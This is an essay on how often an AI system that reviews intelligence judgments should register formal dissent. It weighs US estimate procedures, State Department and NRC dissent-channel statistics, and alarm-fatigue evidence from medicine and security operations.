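# How Often an AI Intelligence Analyst Should Register Formal Dissent

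## What formal dissent is, and why its frequency becomes a choice with AI

In intelligence analysis, formal dissent is a recorded disagreement with a judgment that the responsible body has adopted. It names the dissenting agency or analyst and goes to the judgment's reader or to a senior official. The best-known American examples are the footnotes in National Intelligence Estimates, the papers in which the US intelligence agencies give the president and Congress their joint view of a foreign issue.

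People formally dissent from only a small share of the agencies' judgments, partly because a dissent takes work and can damage its author's standing. The professional risk may have grown recently. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching American analysts to keep quiet. An AI analyst, meaning an AI system that drafts, checks or contests intelligence judgments, has no career to protect and can compare its own view with every judgment in every paper with almost no effort. Because effort and professional risk don't limit its dissents as they do for people, somebody has to choose how often it dissents or the rule that determines this.

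### How an estimate comes about

According to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Intelligence Estimates*, estimates are the most formal strategic analysis that US intelligence agencies produce. They cover how events are likely to unfold on an issue of national importance. The National Intelligence Council is responsible for them. It is a group of senior analysts and outside specialists in the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the US intelligence community.

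An estimate starts with terms of reference, which outline the main questions and who will draft what. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then review it and settle or record their differences. This stage, called coordination, can take a long time. Finally, the DNI and the heads of the agencies concerned consider the text, and the approved estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. A statement in the approved text is called an agreed judgment, which means that the DNI stands behind it as the official position, though some agencies may still think it wrong.

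Christopher Kojm, who chaired the Council from 2009 to 2014, described the final stage in *Change and Continuity* (2015). Estimates go to a board made up of the agencies and chaired by the DNI. Before each meeting, Kojm consulted the agencies and tried to settle as many differences as possible, so that only one or two points were left to discuss. Twice he cancelled the meeting because the gaps were too wide. Where agencies still differed at the end, he saw it as his duty to set out the difference clearly, and to include it in the key judgments if it was important.

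The key judgments are the three or so pages at the front of an estimate, and they were the only part Kojm could count on all senior policymakers to read, so a dissent there reaches the people who decide. A dissent deep in the body of a long paper may reach only specialists. When Kojm arrived, the average estimate ran to 68 pages. He limited the analysis behind the key judgments to 20 pages after a senior White House aide told him that the president would read that much on an important topic.

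A reservation is an objection that someone raises during coordination. Its author may drop it, win a change in the wording, or maintain it until coordination ends, when it becomes a formal dissent.

### What a dissent adds

Policymakers mostly cannot check an intelligence judgment themselves. In *AI and Expertise*, William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says that decision-makers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they cannot attend a foreign government's deliberations or watch an enemy's missile sites in person. Disagreement among the experts is one of the few signs available to them that a judgment is shaky.

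Coordination can hide that sign. According to the Congressional Research Service, John McLaughlin, who had overseen the estimate process as deputy director of central intelligence, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that negotiation waters down judgments. A formal dissent works against this by keeping the sharper alternative on the page next to the text the majority accepted.

The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction shows both the use and the limit of formal dissent. The agencies produced it in about four weeks, and significant parts of it were wrong. Its judgment that Iraq had begun to rebuild a nuclear program depended largely on aluminum tubes, which most agencies, but not all, thought Iraq meant for enriching uranium. A reader who knew about that split knew which evidence to question. But a dissent can only point to a weakness that somebody has noticed, and all the agencies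 shared the broader view that Iraq was determined to rebuild its weapons programs and had made some progress.

### The legal duty

The Iraq estimate helped to change the law. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of DNI and requires the DNI to set up policies and procedures so that disagreements over analysis get a full hearing and policymakers learn of them. Kojm kept that passage in his pocket at board meetings.

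A separate provision covers estimates. The Congressional Research Service quoted it in 2011 as requiring alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". In the unofficial copy of the US Code on the website CustomsMobile, the provision lacks that phrase and directs the Council to produce estimates "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community".

It is unclear how far these provisions apply to an AI. "Elements" are the member agencies and offices, and an AI system is neither, so under this provision its objection would probably count only once an agency had adopted it. The 2004 wording is looser because it does not specify whose differences in judgment policymakers must hear about. Both texts create a duty to bring differences forward, but neither sets a number. Congress left officials to decide which differences deserve a policymaker's time.

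### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose the agencies judge in an estimate that country A will probably not test a long-range missile this year, but they have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on a single source.

"Probably" expresses how likely the event is. Abbot Smith, who helped make the estimates, put "probable" at about 60 or 65 percent in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a once-secret article from 1969. On that scale, the agencies are telling the reader that there is a 35 to 40 percent chance of a test.

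"Low confidence," by contrast, describes the basis for the judgment. The agencies rate their analytic confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on how good the sources are and how well the reasoning holds. These ratings are not percentages. In a 2007 estimate, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option to develop them.

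Dissent probability is the AI's estimate of the chance that the agreed judgment is wrong in a way that matters to the reader. If the AI analyst, like the agencies, puts the chance of a missile test at 40 percent, it does not disagree with them, and a test in November would not by itself prove either of them wrong. The agencies' low confidence is no reason to dissent in this case, since they have already warned the reader that the evidence is thin.

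Now say the AI has found signs that the single source invented its reports, and it thinks the remaining evidence points to preparations for a test. It might put the chance of a test at 80 percent. Allowing for the possibility that it has misread the evidence, it might put the dissent probability, the chance that the agencies' judgment is badly off, at 70 percent. The policymaker will hear about the disagreement if managers have set the threshold (the dissent probability at which a disagreement becomes a formal dissent) at 60 percent, but not if they have set it at 75 percent.

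### False alarms and misses

Wherever the threshold lies, an AI analyst can dissent from a sound judgment (a false alarm) or let a seriously wrong one pass (a miss).

Smith gives an example of a correct estimate and a mistaken one. In March 1957, analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could launch an earth satellite by the end of the year, and Sputnik went up in October. A dissent arguing that the Soviets were years away would have been a false alarm. The estimate of September 19, 1962 gave readers the impression that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba, when it was in fact doing so. If an AI had read the draft and raised no objection, that would have been a miss, and about as serious as any in intelligence analysis.

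Two rates measure how well the AI dissents over many judgments. The hit rate is the share of seriously wrong judgments from which the AI dissented. Precision is the share of its dissents that were justified. Suppose ten judgments in a large batch are seriously wrong, and the AI dissents twelve times, with six of those dissents justified. Its hit rate is six out of ten, and its precision is six out of twelve.

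Hit rate and precision have to be judged together, because an AI can do well on one while doing badly on the other. An AI that dissented from everything would have a perfect hit rate but very low precision. If 95 percent of the judgments in estimates turned out right, as Smith supposed for the sake of argument, at most one in twenty of its dissents would be justified. An AI that dissented once in ten years, when it was nearly certain, might have perfect precision but miss almost every error. Between these extremes, lowering the threshold for dissent generally catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

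### The problem of scale

Smith's article also indicates how many judgments there are to contest. He reckoned that the agencies had produced twelve to fifteen hundred estimates since late 1950, and that scoring them would mean going through at least 25,000 judgments, "probably far more". That comes to a minimum of roughly 17 to 21 judgments per estimate. He also remarked that ten or a dozen estimates would contain several hundred statements to check, which suggests 25 or more in each.

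On the lower figures, even an AI analyst that contested only 5 percent of the judgments would produce about one formal dissent per estimate, or some 1,250 over the period that Smith covered, around 65 a year. The 5 percent is illustrative; no one has measured such a rate. At 20 percent, each estimate would carry three or four. These would add to the human dissents, which Smith noted were already present in one or more footnotes in many of the estimates.

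Kojm's board, by comparison, could usually deal with one or two contested points at a sitting. If the AI's dissents went to the board as an agency's do, one per estimate would take up half or all of that agenda before any agency had spoken. Estimates are also a small part of all the analysis produced. The Council's output doubled between 2010 and 2014, mostly in short papers, some of them a single sheet printed on both sides. Across the agencies, assessments of all kinds run to thousands a year. The people who would have to weigh the AI's objections may also be getting scarcer. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported in November that the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the Council.

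Smith's article offers a good argument against limiting the AI to headline judgments. Most of the 25,000 judgments, he wrote, sit in subordinate clauses, and probably nobody questioned or discussed them. The great majority were easy and correct. But he asked his readers to imagine a sentence from around 1958 that began by assuming relations between the Soviet Union and China would not change. In hindsight that clause would rank among the worst errors in the record, and he doubted that anyone at the time would have seriously challenged it. A tireless AI reader could be most useful in checking background assumptions like this, because busy people pass over them. But there are so many that even a small rate of mistaken objections would bury the good ones.

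### What US agencies had said about AI by late 2026

The CIA has been the most relevant agency because its officials have publicly discussed AI that works on the judgments themselves. In a speech in April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for the agency's analytic platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that Ellis promised they would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the standards of the analytic craft, but would not do the analysts' thinking. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

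Ellis also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no humans were involved and that the coworkers would reach every analytic platform within two years. Defense One worded both points more cautiously. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico story, adds that the assistants are meant to help verify findings and that people will keep making the important decisions.

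The agency's director, John Ratcliffe (2026), took the same position on who decides. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, he promised "smart risks" and fast adoption, and said that good intelligence will always need good judgment, which is for people to exercise. By September, according to MeriTalk, Ellis was telling a conference that officers were already receiving advanced models.

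The Defense Department also reports using AI on a large scale, with 378 uses as of February 2026. But the main example in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, is a detection system called Maven. It picks out objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity, before anyone has written a judgment to disagree with.

Neither Ellis nor Ratcliffe announced a formal dissent function for AI in these remarks. They speak for one agency, and others may have plans that are unannounced or less noticed. The closest thing in the CIA's plans is comparing drafts with tradecraft standards, which falls well short of dissent. The law already requires people to do a version of that work. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 50, §3364*, reviewers who did not write a report check, among other things, whether it used all the sources, described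 their quality, expressed uncertainty and considered other explanations. A draft can pass all of these checks and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Outside government, some practitioners want AI to preserve far more of the argument. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by a team building a private intelligence service, proposes a record of every hypothesis and source judgment behind an assessment, which the customer can search at will. The team leaves the judgments to people because a model's account of its own reasoning does not reliably show why it reached a conclusion. This is a particular problem for AI dissent, because a reader weighing a dissenting footnote wants to know the reasons for it, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. The evidence the AI cites therefore has to support the dissent without them.

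*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, also warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. An AI false alarm may therefore look credible, and someone has to spend time finding out that it is wrong.

The choice of dissent rate determines how much of readers' time dissents take up. If the AI dissents too readily, readers may develop alarm fatigue, a drop in attention caused by too many alerts or too many unhelpful ones. Uptake, the share of dissents they examine and answer on the merits, then falls, and justified dissents go unread along with the rest. If the AI holds back too much, readers have time for every dissent they receive, but the next judgment like the one on Cuba goes to the president uncontested.

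## How often people use formal dissent channels, and why

How often people formally dissent is a natural starting point for estimating how often an AI analyst should. There is little public evidence for national estimates. Smith noted that many of them had one or more footnotes, which is too vague to give a rate. Better figures exist for other parts of the US government, especially the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the nuclear industry. Their staff mostly contest foreign policy and reactor safety rather than intelligence judgments, so the comparison with an AI analyst is indirect.

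### The recorded rates

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in April 1972, during the Vietnam War, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). Employees who disagree with a policy can use it to write to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials. The Secretary's planning staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2017 paper *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*.

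*Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* describes two procedures for disagreeing at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). People who write or review a draft can file a non-concurrence against it. Any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already established. A non-concurrence is therefore close to a reservation in the coordination of an intelligence estimate, and a differing professional opinion is close to a formal dissent. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that the vast majority of the agency's thousands of decisions a year involve neither procedure.

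*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), also gives rougher figures for NASA and the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

| Channel | Period | Uses a year | Known denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | 1972–2017 | almost 9 | about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service staff in 2017 | The Foreign Service Journal; Congressional Research Service |
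| NRC differing professional opinions | 2010–2018 | a little over 3 | thousands of decisions a year | POGO; Nuclear News |
| NRC non-concurrences | 2010–2018 | almost 15 | thousands of decisions a year | POGO; Nuclear News |
| Both NRC procedures together | latest figure, March 2026 | about 10 or fewer | thousands of decisions a year | Nuclear News |
| USAID Direct Channel | 2013–2017 | a handful | about 3,500 direct employees and more contract staff | POGO |
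| NASA Safety Reporting System | 1987–2020 | almost 25 | unknown | POGO |

Nine messages a year from 25,000 people is about one a year for every 2,800 people. The ratio is rough because staff numbers changed over the decades and USAID employees could also use the channel. At the NRC, staff formally contest at most one decision in 200, assuming "thousands" of decisions means at least two thousand.

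The NRC's latest figure is well below the roughly 18 filings a year that its two procedures together received in the 2010s. Differing professional opinions were already rare, with the NRC (2014) counting 28 since 2004, or two to three a year.

Dissent messages sometimes come in bursts that annual averages don't show. In 1977, when the Carter administration encouraged dissent, State Department staff sent a record 33 messages by The Foreign Service Journal's count, or 28 by the journalist Kai Bird's in *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984). As many as a dozen came from one man, Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia. By 1983 the annual total had fallen to five. In the first weeks of the 2023 war between Israel and Hamas, diplomats sent at least three messages criticizing US policy on the conflict, according to *Facing State Dept dissent over Gaza, Blinken tells staff* (2023), a Reuters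 report published in Dawn. That was a third of the number sent in an average year.

The number of messages is also a poor measure of how many people disagree, because a message counts once no matter how many people sign it. In 2016, 51 diplomats signed a message on Syria, and the next year nearly 1,000 signed one against President Trump's first travel ban.

### Why people hold back

Filing a formal dissent takes work and creates work for others. An NRC employee's differing professional opinion has normally gone to a panel of at least three people, who interview staff and write a report before a senior official decides. POGO found that most cases from 2005 to 2013 took 200 to 300 days, rather than the recommended 120. Lutz and Cole (2025) report in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* that deliberation has sometimes lasted years. They drew on a workshop and interviews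 with former commissioners, managers and staff.

People may also hesitate to use formal channels because of what colleagues will think. One former diplomat called the Dissent Channel a "nuclear option", and one dissenter at the NRC said senior executives there compared differing professional opinions to nuclear bombs. A diplomat who uses the channel goes over a supervisor's head, which coworkers may see as arrogance or as proof that the diplomat couldn't persuade anyone in the ordinary way.

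Many people fear that dissent will hurt their careers, whether or not managers actually retaliate. State Department officers must leave if they aren't promoted within a set time, so a reputation for being difficult can end a career. In a 2016 NRC survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported some bad consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In 2013, three-quarters of the respondents who had filed a non-concurrence said they had received a worse performance rating because of it. These samples are tiny because so few people file, and they record only perceptions, but people decide whether to file based on such perceptions.

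Fear can also lead officers to leave facts out of their first drafts, and a dissent channel cannot recover those facts. The American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026) reports a survey with 1,061 responses from diplomats. Some respondents said that reports from the field had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported.

Some insiders explain low use more favorably, saying that people settle their differences informally. Most dissent at the State Department happens in memos, meetings and conversations, according to The Foreign Service Journal. A former senior USAID official told POGO that employees could easily reach the agency's leadership without the formal channel. POGO objected that contract staff lacked that access and still rarely used the channel, though it conceded that USAID had barely advertised the channel.

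Disagreements settled informally leave few records. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, concluded that nobody can measure how often staff resolve a disagreement in the normal course of work. Harrison added that the number of formal filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it does not measure how well the procedures work. State Department officials similarly disagreed about why Dissent Channel use collapsed in the early 1980s. The director general of the Foreign Service suggested to Bird that the decline might mean the system was succeeding. The recent chairman of the department's Open Forum, a staff group that was supposed to monitor the channel, blamed fear. The under secretary for political affairs said he didn't know whether the cause was orthodoxy or fear of the consequences.

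Leaders' attitudes affect how often people dissent. A department historian said in Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* that some secretaries of state have valued dissent more than others. The number of messages fell from about 30 in 1977 to five in 1983, and a sudden improvement in American foreign policy is unlikely to explain the drop. An AI designer who used 1977 as a model would choose a rate six times as high as one who used 1983.

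An intelligence agency that disagrees with an estimate sometimes keeps quiet and hopes another agency will object. Robert Carlin spent 13 years as a division chief in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), which reviews estimates alongside the CIA and other agencies. His paper *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* says that analysts rarely agree on anything and don't mind saying they will dissent in a footnote, but their superiors lose their nerve. When an agency leaves the objection to INR, the reader sees one dissenting agency although two or three disagreed, or sees none if INR doesn't object either.

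### What a personal cost screens out

If dissent is difficult or risky, people will probably save it for objections they believe in, which is the best argument for leaving some of the difficulty and risk in place. But these can also silence people who are right, and we can't tell from a low filing rate which effect is larger.

Suppose the staff of a hypothetical office have 100 objections, of which 20 are sound and 80 are weak. If they filed them all, precision (the share of filed objections that are sound) would be 20 percent. Now suppose that filing is unpleasant enough to deter nine in ten of the weak objections but only half of the sound ones. Staff then file 18 objections, ten of them sound. Precision rises to 56 percent, but ten sound objections go unfiled. In a more fearful office with the same 100 objections, the unpleasantness deters nine in ten of both kinds. Staff file ten objections,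 only two of them sound, so precision is still 20 percent and 18 sound objections go unfiled. An outsider who knew only that the first office filed 18 dissents and the second filed ten could easily think the second was more disciplined.

People with strong evidence may be more likely to file, since they have a better chance of winning and so more to gain. But how hard it is to dissent also depends on the author's temperament, the supervisor's temper and the date of the next promotion board, which are unrelated to the evidence. According to POGO, the retired diplomat Joseph Cassidy once told a colleague to stay away from the channel unless "this is the issue of her career". That advice selects for dissenters who care a great deal about an issue, but they can still be wrong about it.

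At the NRC, the burden of filing seems to be an imperfect screen in two ways. King said that many of the issues staff raise formally "are not all that safety significant", so the burden has not kept minor objections out. Some of the former staff whom Lutz and Cole consulted also said that certain filers aren't trying to overturn anything and only want their view acknowledged and recorded. The likelihood of being right has little effect on whether these people file.

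Harrison defined a viable differing view as one that would, under the right conditions, substantially change a decision or the basis for it. He said the agency must avoid two outcomes, one where nobody raises a viable view and one where somebody does but the reviewers wrongly reject it. He did not estimate how often either happens, and the first would be very hard to count. His interviews suggested that people choose not to file when they expect a bad experience, and that they expect one largely because they think the procedures don't work.

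People may report more often when doing so carries less personal risk. NASA's Safety Reporting System has drawn more reports a year than any other channel in the table. Reports go by mail to a contractor, who removes identifying details before passing them on. But the system also accepts any safety concern about a NASA activity, not only disagreements with a decision, so anonymity may explain only part of the difference.

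An AI analyst faces none of these risks. When a diplomat files a dissent, the Secretary of State learns at least that somebody thought the point worth a risk. An AI's dissent carries no such information, and neither does an objection from an officer assigned to play devil's advocate. The reader can judge the AI's dissent only by the evidence it cites, the dissent probability it states and the AI's record on earlier judgments.

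An AI's silence, though, could be more informative than a person's. A diplomat who says nothing may agree, may be afraid, or may have settled the matter informally. If an AI checks every judgment against a threshold that the reader knows, its silence means that it put the dissent probability below that threshold. The AI may have been wrong to do so, but the reader does not have to guess why it was silent.

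### Whether rarity gives a dissent its force

Insiders often think a dissent has authority because it is rare. Carlin wrote that a single dissenting footnote "may have a regal air", while a series of them "begins to look whiney", and that no tough-minded agency wants to look like that. If the same holds for AI, a designer should have it dissent rarely, even when it has more good objections, because each new dissent would weaken the others.

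However, Carlin was referring to footnotes that state only that the text is wrong or the evidence is insufficient, without giving a reason or an alternative. Many footnotes are like this because space is short. Readers would tire of a series of them from anyone. His remark doesn't address how readers would respond to a series of dissents that each explained a different reading of the evidence.

Carlin's own bureau, INR, fits the rule poorly. By his account it probably took proportionally more footnotes than any other intelligence agency in the world, yet this did not keep its objections on Iraq's weapons from becoming the best known of recent times. They became famous, however, after events had shown the estimate to be wrong, and the estimate's main judgments had gone to policymakers despite them. Carlin thought that nobody expects a footnote to change anyone's mind.

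Purcell, the labor officer who sent up to a dozen dissents in a year, was in conflict with his embassy before he used the Dissent Channel, so his case does not prove that frequent dissenters lose their audience. His ambassador had attached a note to his annual labor report calling it tendentious, and Purcell turned to the channel when the embassy refused to forward his reporting. His superiors gave him the worst rating he had ever received, and he took early retirement. A grievance board later found that they had penalized him for using the channel. They had cited three examples of faulty judgment, but an expert witness considered his judgment correct in all three. Anyone who discounted Purcell because he dissented so often would have dismissed good reporting.

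Rare dissents don't reliably get a hearing either. Only three messages had been sent in 1984 by November, and a group of reform-minded State Department staff charged that neither the Secretary nor the under secretary ever saw them. An officer at a consulate in Poland had used the channel to warn, correctly, that the government was about to impose martial law, but he got no answer because martial law came before the department had replied. In 2025 a group of USAID and State Department officers sent a message opposing the dismantling of USAID. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported that ten of them won an award from their professional association for it. According to a remark in the same issue, the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed.

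The Congressional Research Service looked at the few messages that have become public, including those on the Iraq war, Syria and the travel ban, and found little sign that they had shifted policy. The exception was a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some credit with helping to bring about the Dayton peace accords. These cases are a skewed sample, because messages that leak tend to concern the largest controversies, where an administration is least likely to give way. The Foreign Service Journal says dissents often have a quieter influence, prompting a policy review or changing a timetable, but gives no count. Bird describes a few such cases. In one, the department had signs put up for American travelers after a diplomat in Panama warned of danger on the Pan American highway.

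The NRC's differing professional opinions are even rarer than State's dissent messages, yet they seem to achieve more. POGO found that it is not uncommon for them to lead the NRC to change or clarify its policies. In 2019 managers rejected an employee's dissent about reactor fuel, the employee appealed, and the NRC then clarified its policies and changed several procedures. The difference probably has less to do with how often employees dissent than with what each agency has to do in response. At the NRC, reviewers normally examine the claim, an official has to decide it, and the employee can appeal, while the author of a State message can expect a reply that may just restate the policy. The subject matter may also explain part of the difference, since a question about reactor fuel is easier to settle by examination than one about policy toward Syria.

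None of this tests Carlin's remark well, because hardly anyone uses a dissent channel often enough to become known for it. Appeals courts and central bank committees are better suited to the question. Many of them publish who voted against the majority, so researchers can compare frequent and infrequent dissenters. But a judge who dissents constantly may have little influence because the dissents are weak, or because the judge's views are far from everyone else's, and either could look like the effect of frequency. A central banker who votes alone for a rate cut may see the committee cut rates a month later because the economy has worsened. To isolate the effect of frequency, a researcher would have to compare dissents of similar quality from members who dissent at different rates. Managers of an AI channel could run that comparison directly by showing the same dissent to similar readers,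 alone to some and among several others to the rest.

### What a designer can take from the human rates

Suppose a designer copied the NRC's rate and let the AI contest one judgment in 200. Over the 25,000 judgments Smith estimates, that would make 125 dissents in about 19 years, or six or seven a year, close to the State Department's average. If 5 percent of the judgments were wrong, as Smith supposes, there would be 1,250 errors, and the AI would leave nine in ten uncontested even if every dissent found one. Many of those errors would be too small to matter to a policymaker, so 125 dissents might still be enough. To find out, the designer would need to know how many errors were serious, which can't be determined by counting filings.

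The State Department's rate of one message a year for every 2,800 employees is even harder to apply to an AI system, which has no clear headcount because it might run as a single program or as ten thousand copies.

Senior NRC managers told Harrison that they would keep both procedures even if no filing ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal way to speak and get an answer. An employee who wants only to go on record has a fair claim to do so, but that purpose doesn't apply to an AI, whose dissent is justified only by what it adds for the reader.

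In the 2010s, NRC staff filed between four and five non-concurrences for every differing professional opinion. POGO suggested that staff may prefer non-concurrences because the process is simpler and concerns proposals rather than final decisions. An AI analyst can similarly raise most of its objections while a draft is still open and easy to correct, and keep formal dissent for those that remain unresolved.

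The human figures are most useful for understanding the people who have to answer dissents. The NRC fell behind on about 18 filings a year, partly because it gave the reviews to staff on top of their normal work. Its managers chose to vary the effort put into each reply rather than make filing harder. Under its March 2026 rules, the agency ranks each filing by its importance for safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the issue, and frees the reviewers from other duties. It now aims to finish a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days, down from an earlier goal of 135. The only evidence so far that this will work is two trial non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days.

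If the NRC meets its new targets, the same number of reviewers could handle several times as many filings, but that would still be dozens a year. An AI that contested even 5 percent of the judgments in all the intelligence agencies' assessments would file far more.

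## What too many alerts do to the people who receive them

Intelligence agencies do not appear to have published any trial of how readers respond to frequent dissents. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, weather warnings, air traffic control and computer security, where people have received too many alerts for decades. Most of this evidence supports the idea of alarm fatigue, and the exceptions help explain what causes it.

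### Volume, false alarms and repetition

The simplest reason alerts go unread is volume. If an official has time to read five dissents a week and receives twenty, fifteen go unread, even if all twenty are right. Security teams that watch company networks for intruders have this problem. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures from the security company Vectra AI, according to which these teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67 percent of them.

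People learn from false alarms that an alert is usually not worth their time. The same teams reported that 83 percent of their alerts were false. Someone who ignores alerts like these isn't necessarily careless, since ignoring them is usually the right choice.

Correct alerts can still tire people when they are repeated. Suppose an AI analyst disagrees with an assumption about Russia's relations with China that appears in thirty papers a year. If it dissents every time, the reader learns nothing new after the first dissent.

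Managers need to know which cause they face, because a remedy for one may not help with another. Raising the threshold for dissent cuts the number of dissents and usually the share that are false alarms, but it may not reduce repetition. If the AI is very sure of its view on Russia and China, all thirty dissents will pass the higher threshold, while less certain dissents on new subjects disappear.

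### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

Researchers distinguish two ways people depend on a warning system: compliance, which is acting when it sounds an alert, and reliance, which is assuming all is well when it is silent. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, and the experimental data tend to support this.

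Applied to dissent, this means that readers who have seen many poor dissents will start to skip them. They will also stop taking the AI's silence as reassurance if they learn that it raised no objection to a judgment that later failed. If an agency raises the threshold for dissent so that readers keep heeding the dissents they get (compliance), the AI will let more errors pass, and readers may stop trusting its silence (reliance).

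Readers who don't know how managers have set the system can also stop trusting that a lack of alerts means nothing is wrong. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at a Carnegie Mellon University group that checks health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. The group's first system produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. When a batch contained nothing interesting, the reviewers couldn't tell whether there was little to find that day or the thresholds were wrong. They gave up on the alerts and went back to inspecting data by hand, guided by intuition and news reports.

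The group then replaced the alerts with a ranked list, so that reviewers could start with the most unusual data and stop when the rest no longer seemed worth their time. Reviewers worked 54 times as fast as with the old methods. The new system also had a better interface and only a few people used it, so ranking may not account for all of the speedup. But the first system's failure shows that people can respond to too many alerts by abandoning systematic checking.

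### The arithmetic of rare errors

Even an accurate AI will produce many false alarms if the errors it looks for are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls this a main cause of alert fatigue in computer security, where real attacks are a tiny share of the activity that software examines.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 agreed judgments are seriously wrong and the other 950 are sound. A looser AI contests 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the sound ones, while a stricter AI contests 60 percent and 2 percent.

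| | Looser AI | Stricter AI |
|---|---|---|
| Justified dissents | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| All dissents | 135 | 49 |
| Precision | 30% | 61% |
| Serious errors among the judgments it leaves alone | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 20 of 951 (2.1%) |

The looser AI is right about nine sound judgments in ten, which seems respectable, yet most of its dissents are mistaken. There are 19 times as many sound judgments as wrong ones, so a small error rate on the sound ones swamps the successes. In general, if *b* is the share of judgments that are seriously wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the share of sound judgments that the AI contests, then

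precision = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

When 5 percent of judgments are wrong, precision reaches one half only if *H* is at least 19 times *F*. *H* is 8 times *F* for the looser AI and 30 times *F* for the stricter one.

Moving from the stricter AI to the looser one adds 86 dissents, of which only ten are justified. Those ten could include another Cuba, so the extra false alarms might be worth accepting if readers kept examining every dissent. But if readers examine 90 percent of the stricter AI's dissents, they see 27 of its 30 justified ones. To see more than that with the looser AI, they would have to examine more than about 68 percent of its dissents. The looser AI does worse whenever readers examine its dissents at less than three-quarters of the rate at which they examine the stricter AI's.

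The figure of 50 serious errors may well be too high, since Smith's 5 percent covered errors of every kind. If just ten judgments in 1,000 were seriously wrong, the stricter AI would produce six justified dissents and about 20 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 61 to 23 percent, although the AI had not changed. Precision would fall in the same way if an agency's analysts improved and made fewer serious errors.

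"False alarm rate" can mean the share of sound judgments that an AI contests or the share of its dissents that are false alarms. The looser AI contests 10 percent of sound judgments, but 70 percent of its dissents are false alarms, compared with 39 percent for the stricter AI. Readers experience the second rate, which is also the kind that most studies of alarm fatigue report.

### Evidence from medicine

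*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an earlier finding that clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of the drug safety warnings their software shows them. Many of those warnings had little clinical relevance. Patient monitors are worse. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites figures showing that 85 to 99.4 percent of their alarms are invalid.

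However, an override isn't proof of fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it duplicates an earlier one or because going ahead is medically justified. A policymaker can likewise read a dissent carefully and reject it, which still counts as uptake.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the possible causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analyzed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinics' software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and overdue tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders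 and almost none of the drug warnings.

Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would accept 14 percent at four and about 10 percent at five. The total accepted would also fall, from 0.6 reminders per visit to 0.56 and then 0.49.

Repetition separately reduced acceptance. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For every five-percentage-point rise in this share, acceptance fell by 10 percent. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode its repeats 88 percent of the time. The number of patients or visits they had per year made no difference.

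These results come from comparing clinicians with one another, without experimentally changing the number of alerts they received. The 30 percent may therefore partly reflect other differences, such as how complicated the patients were, although the researchers tried to adjust for that. Clinicians who got more drug warnings also accepted more of the reminders, which is hard to explain if volume alone causes fatigue.

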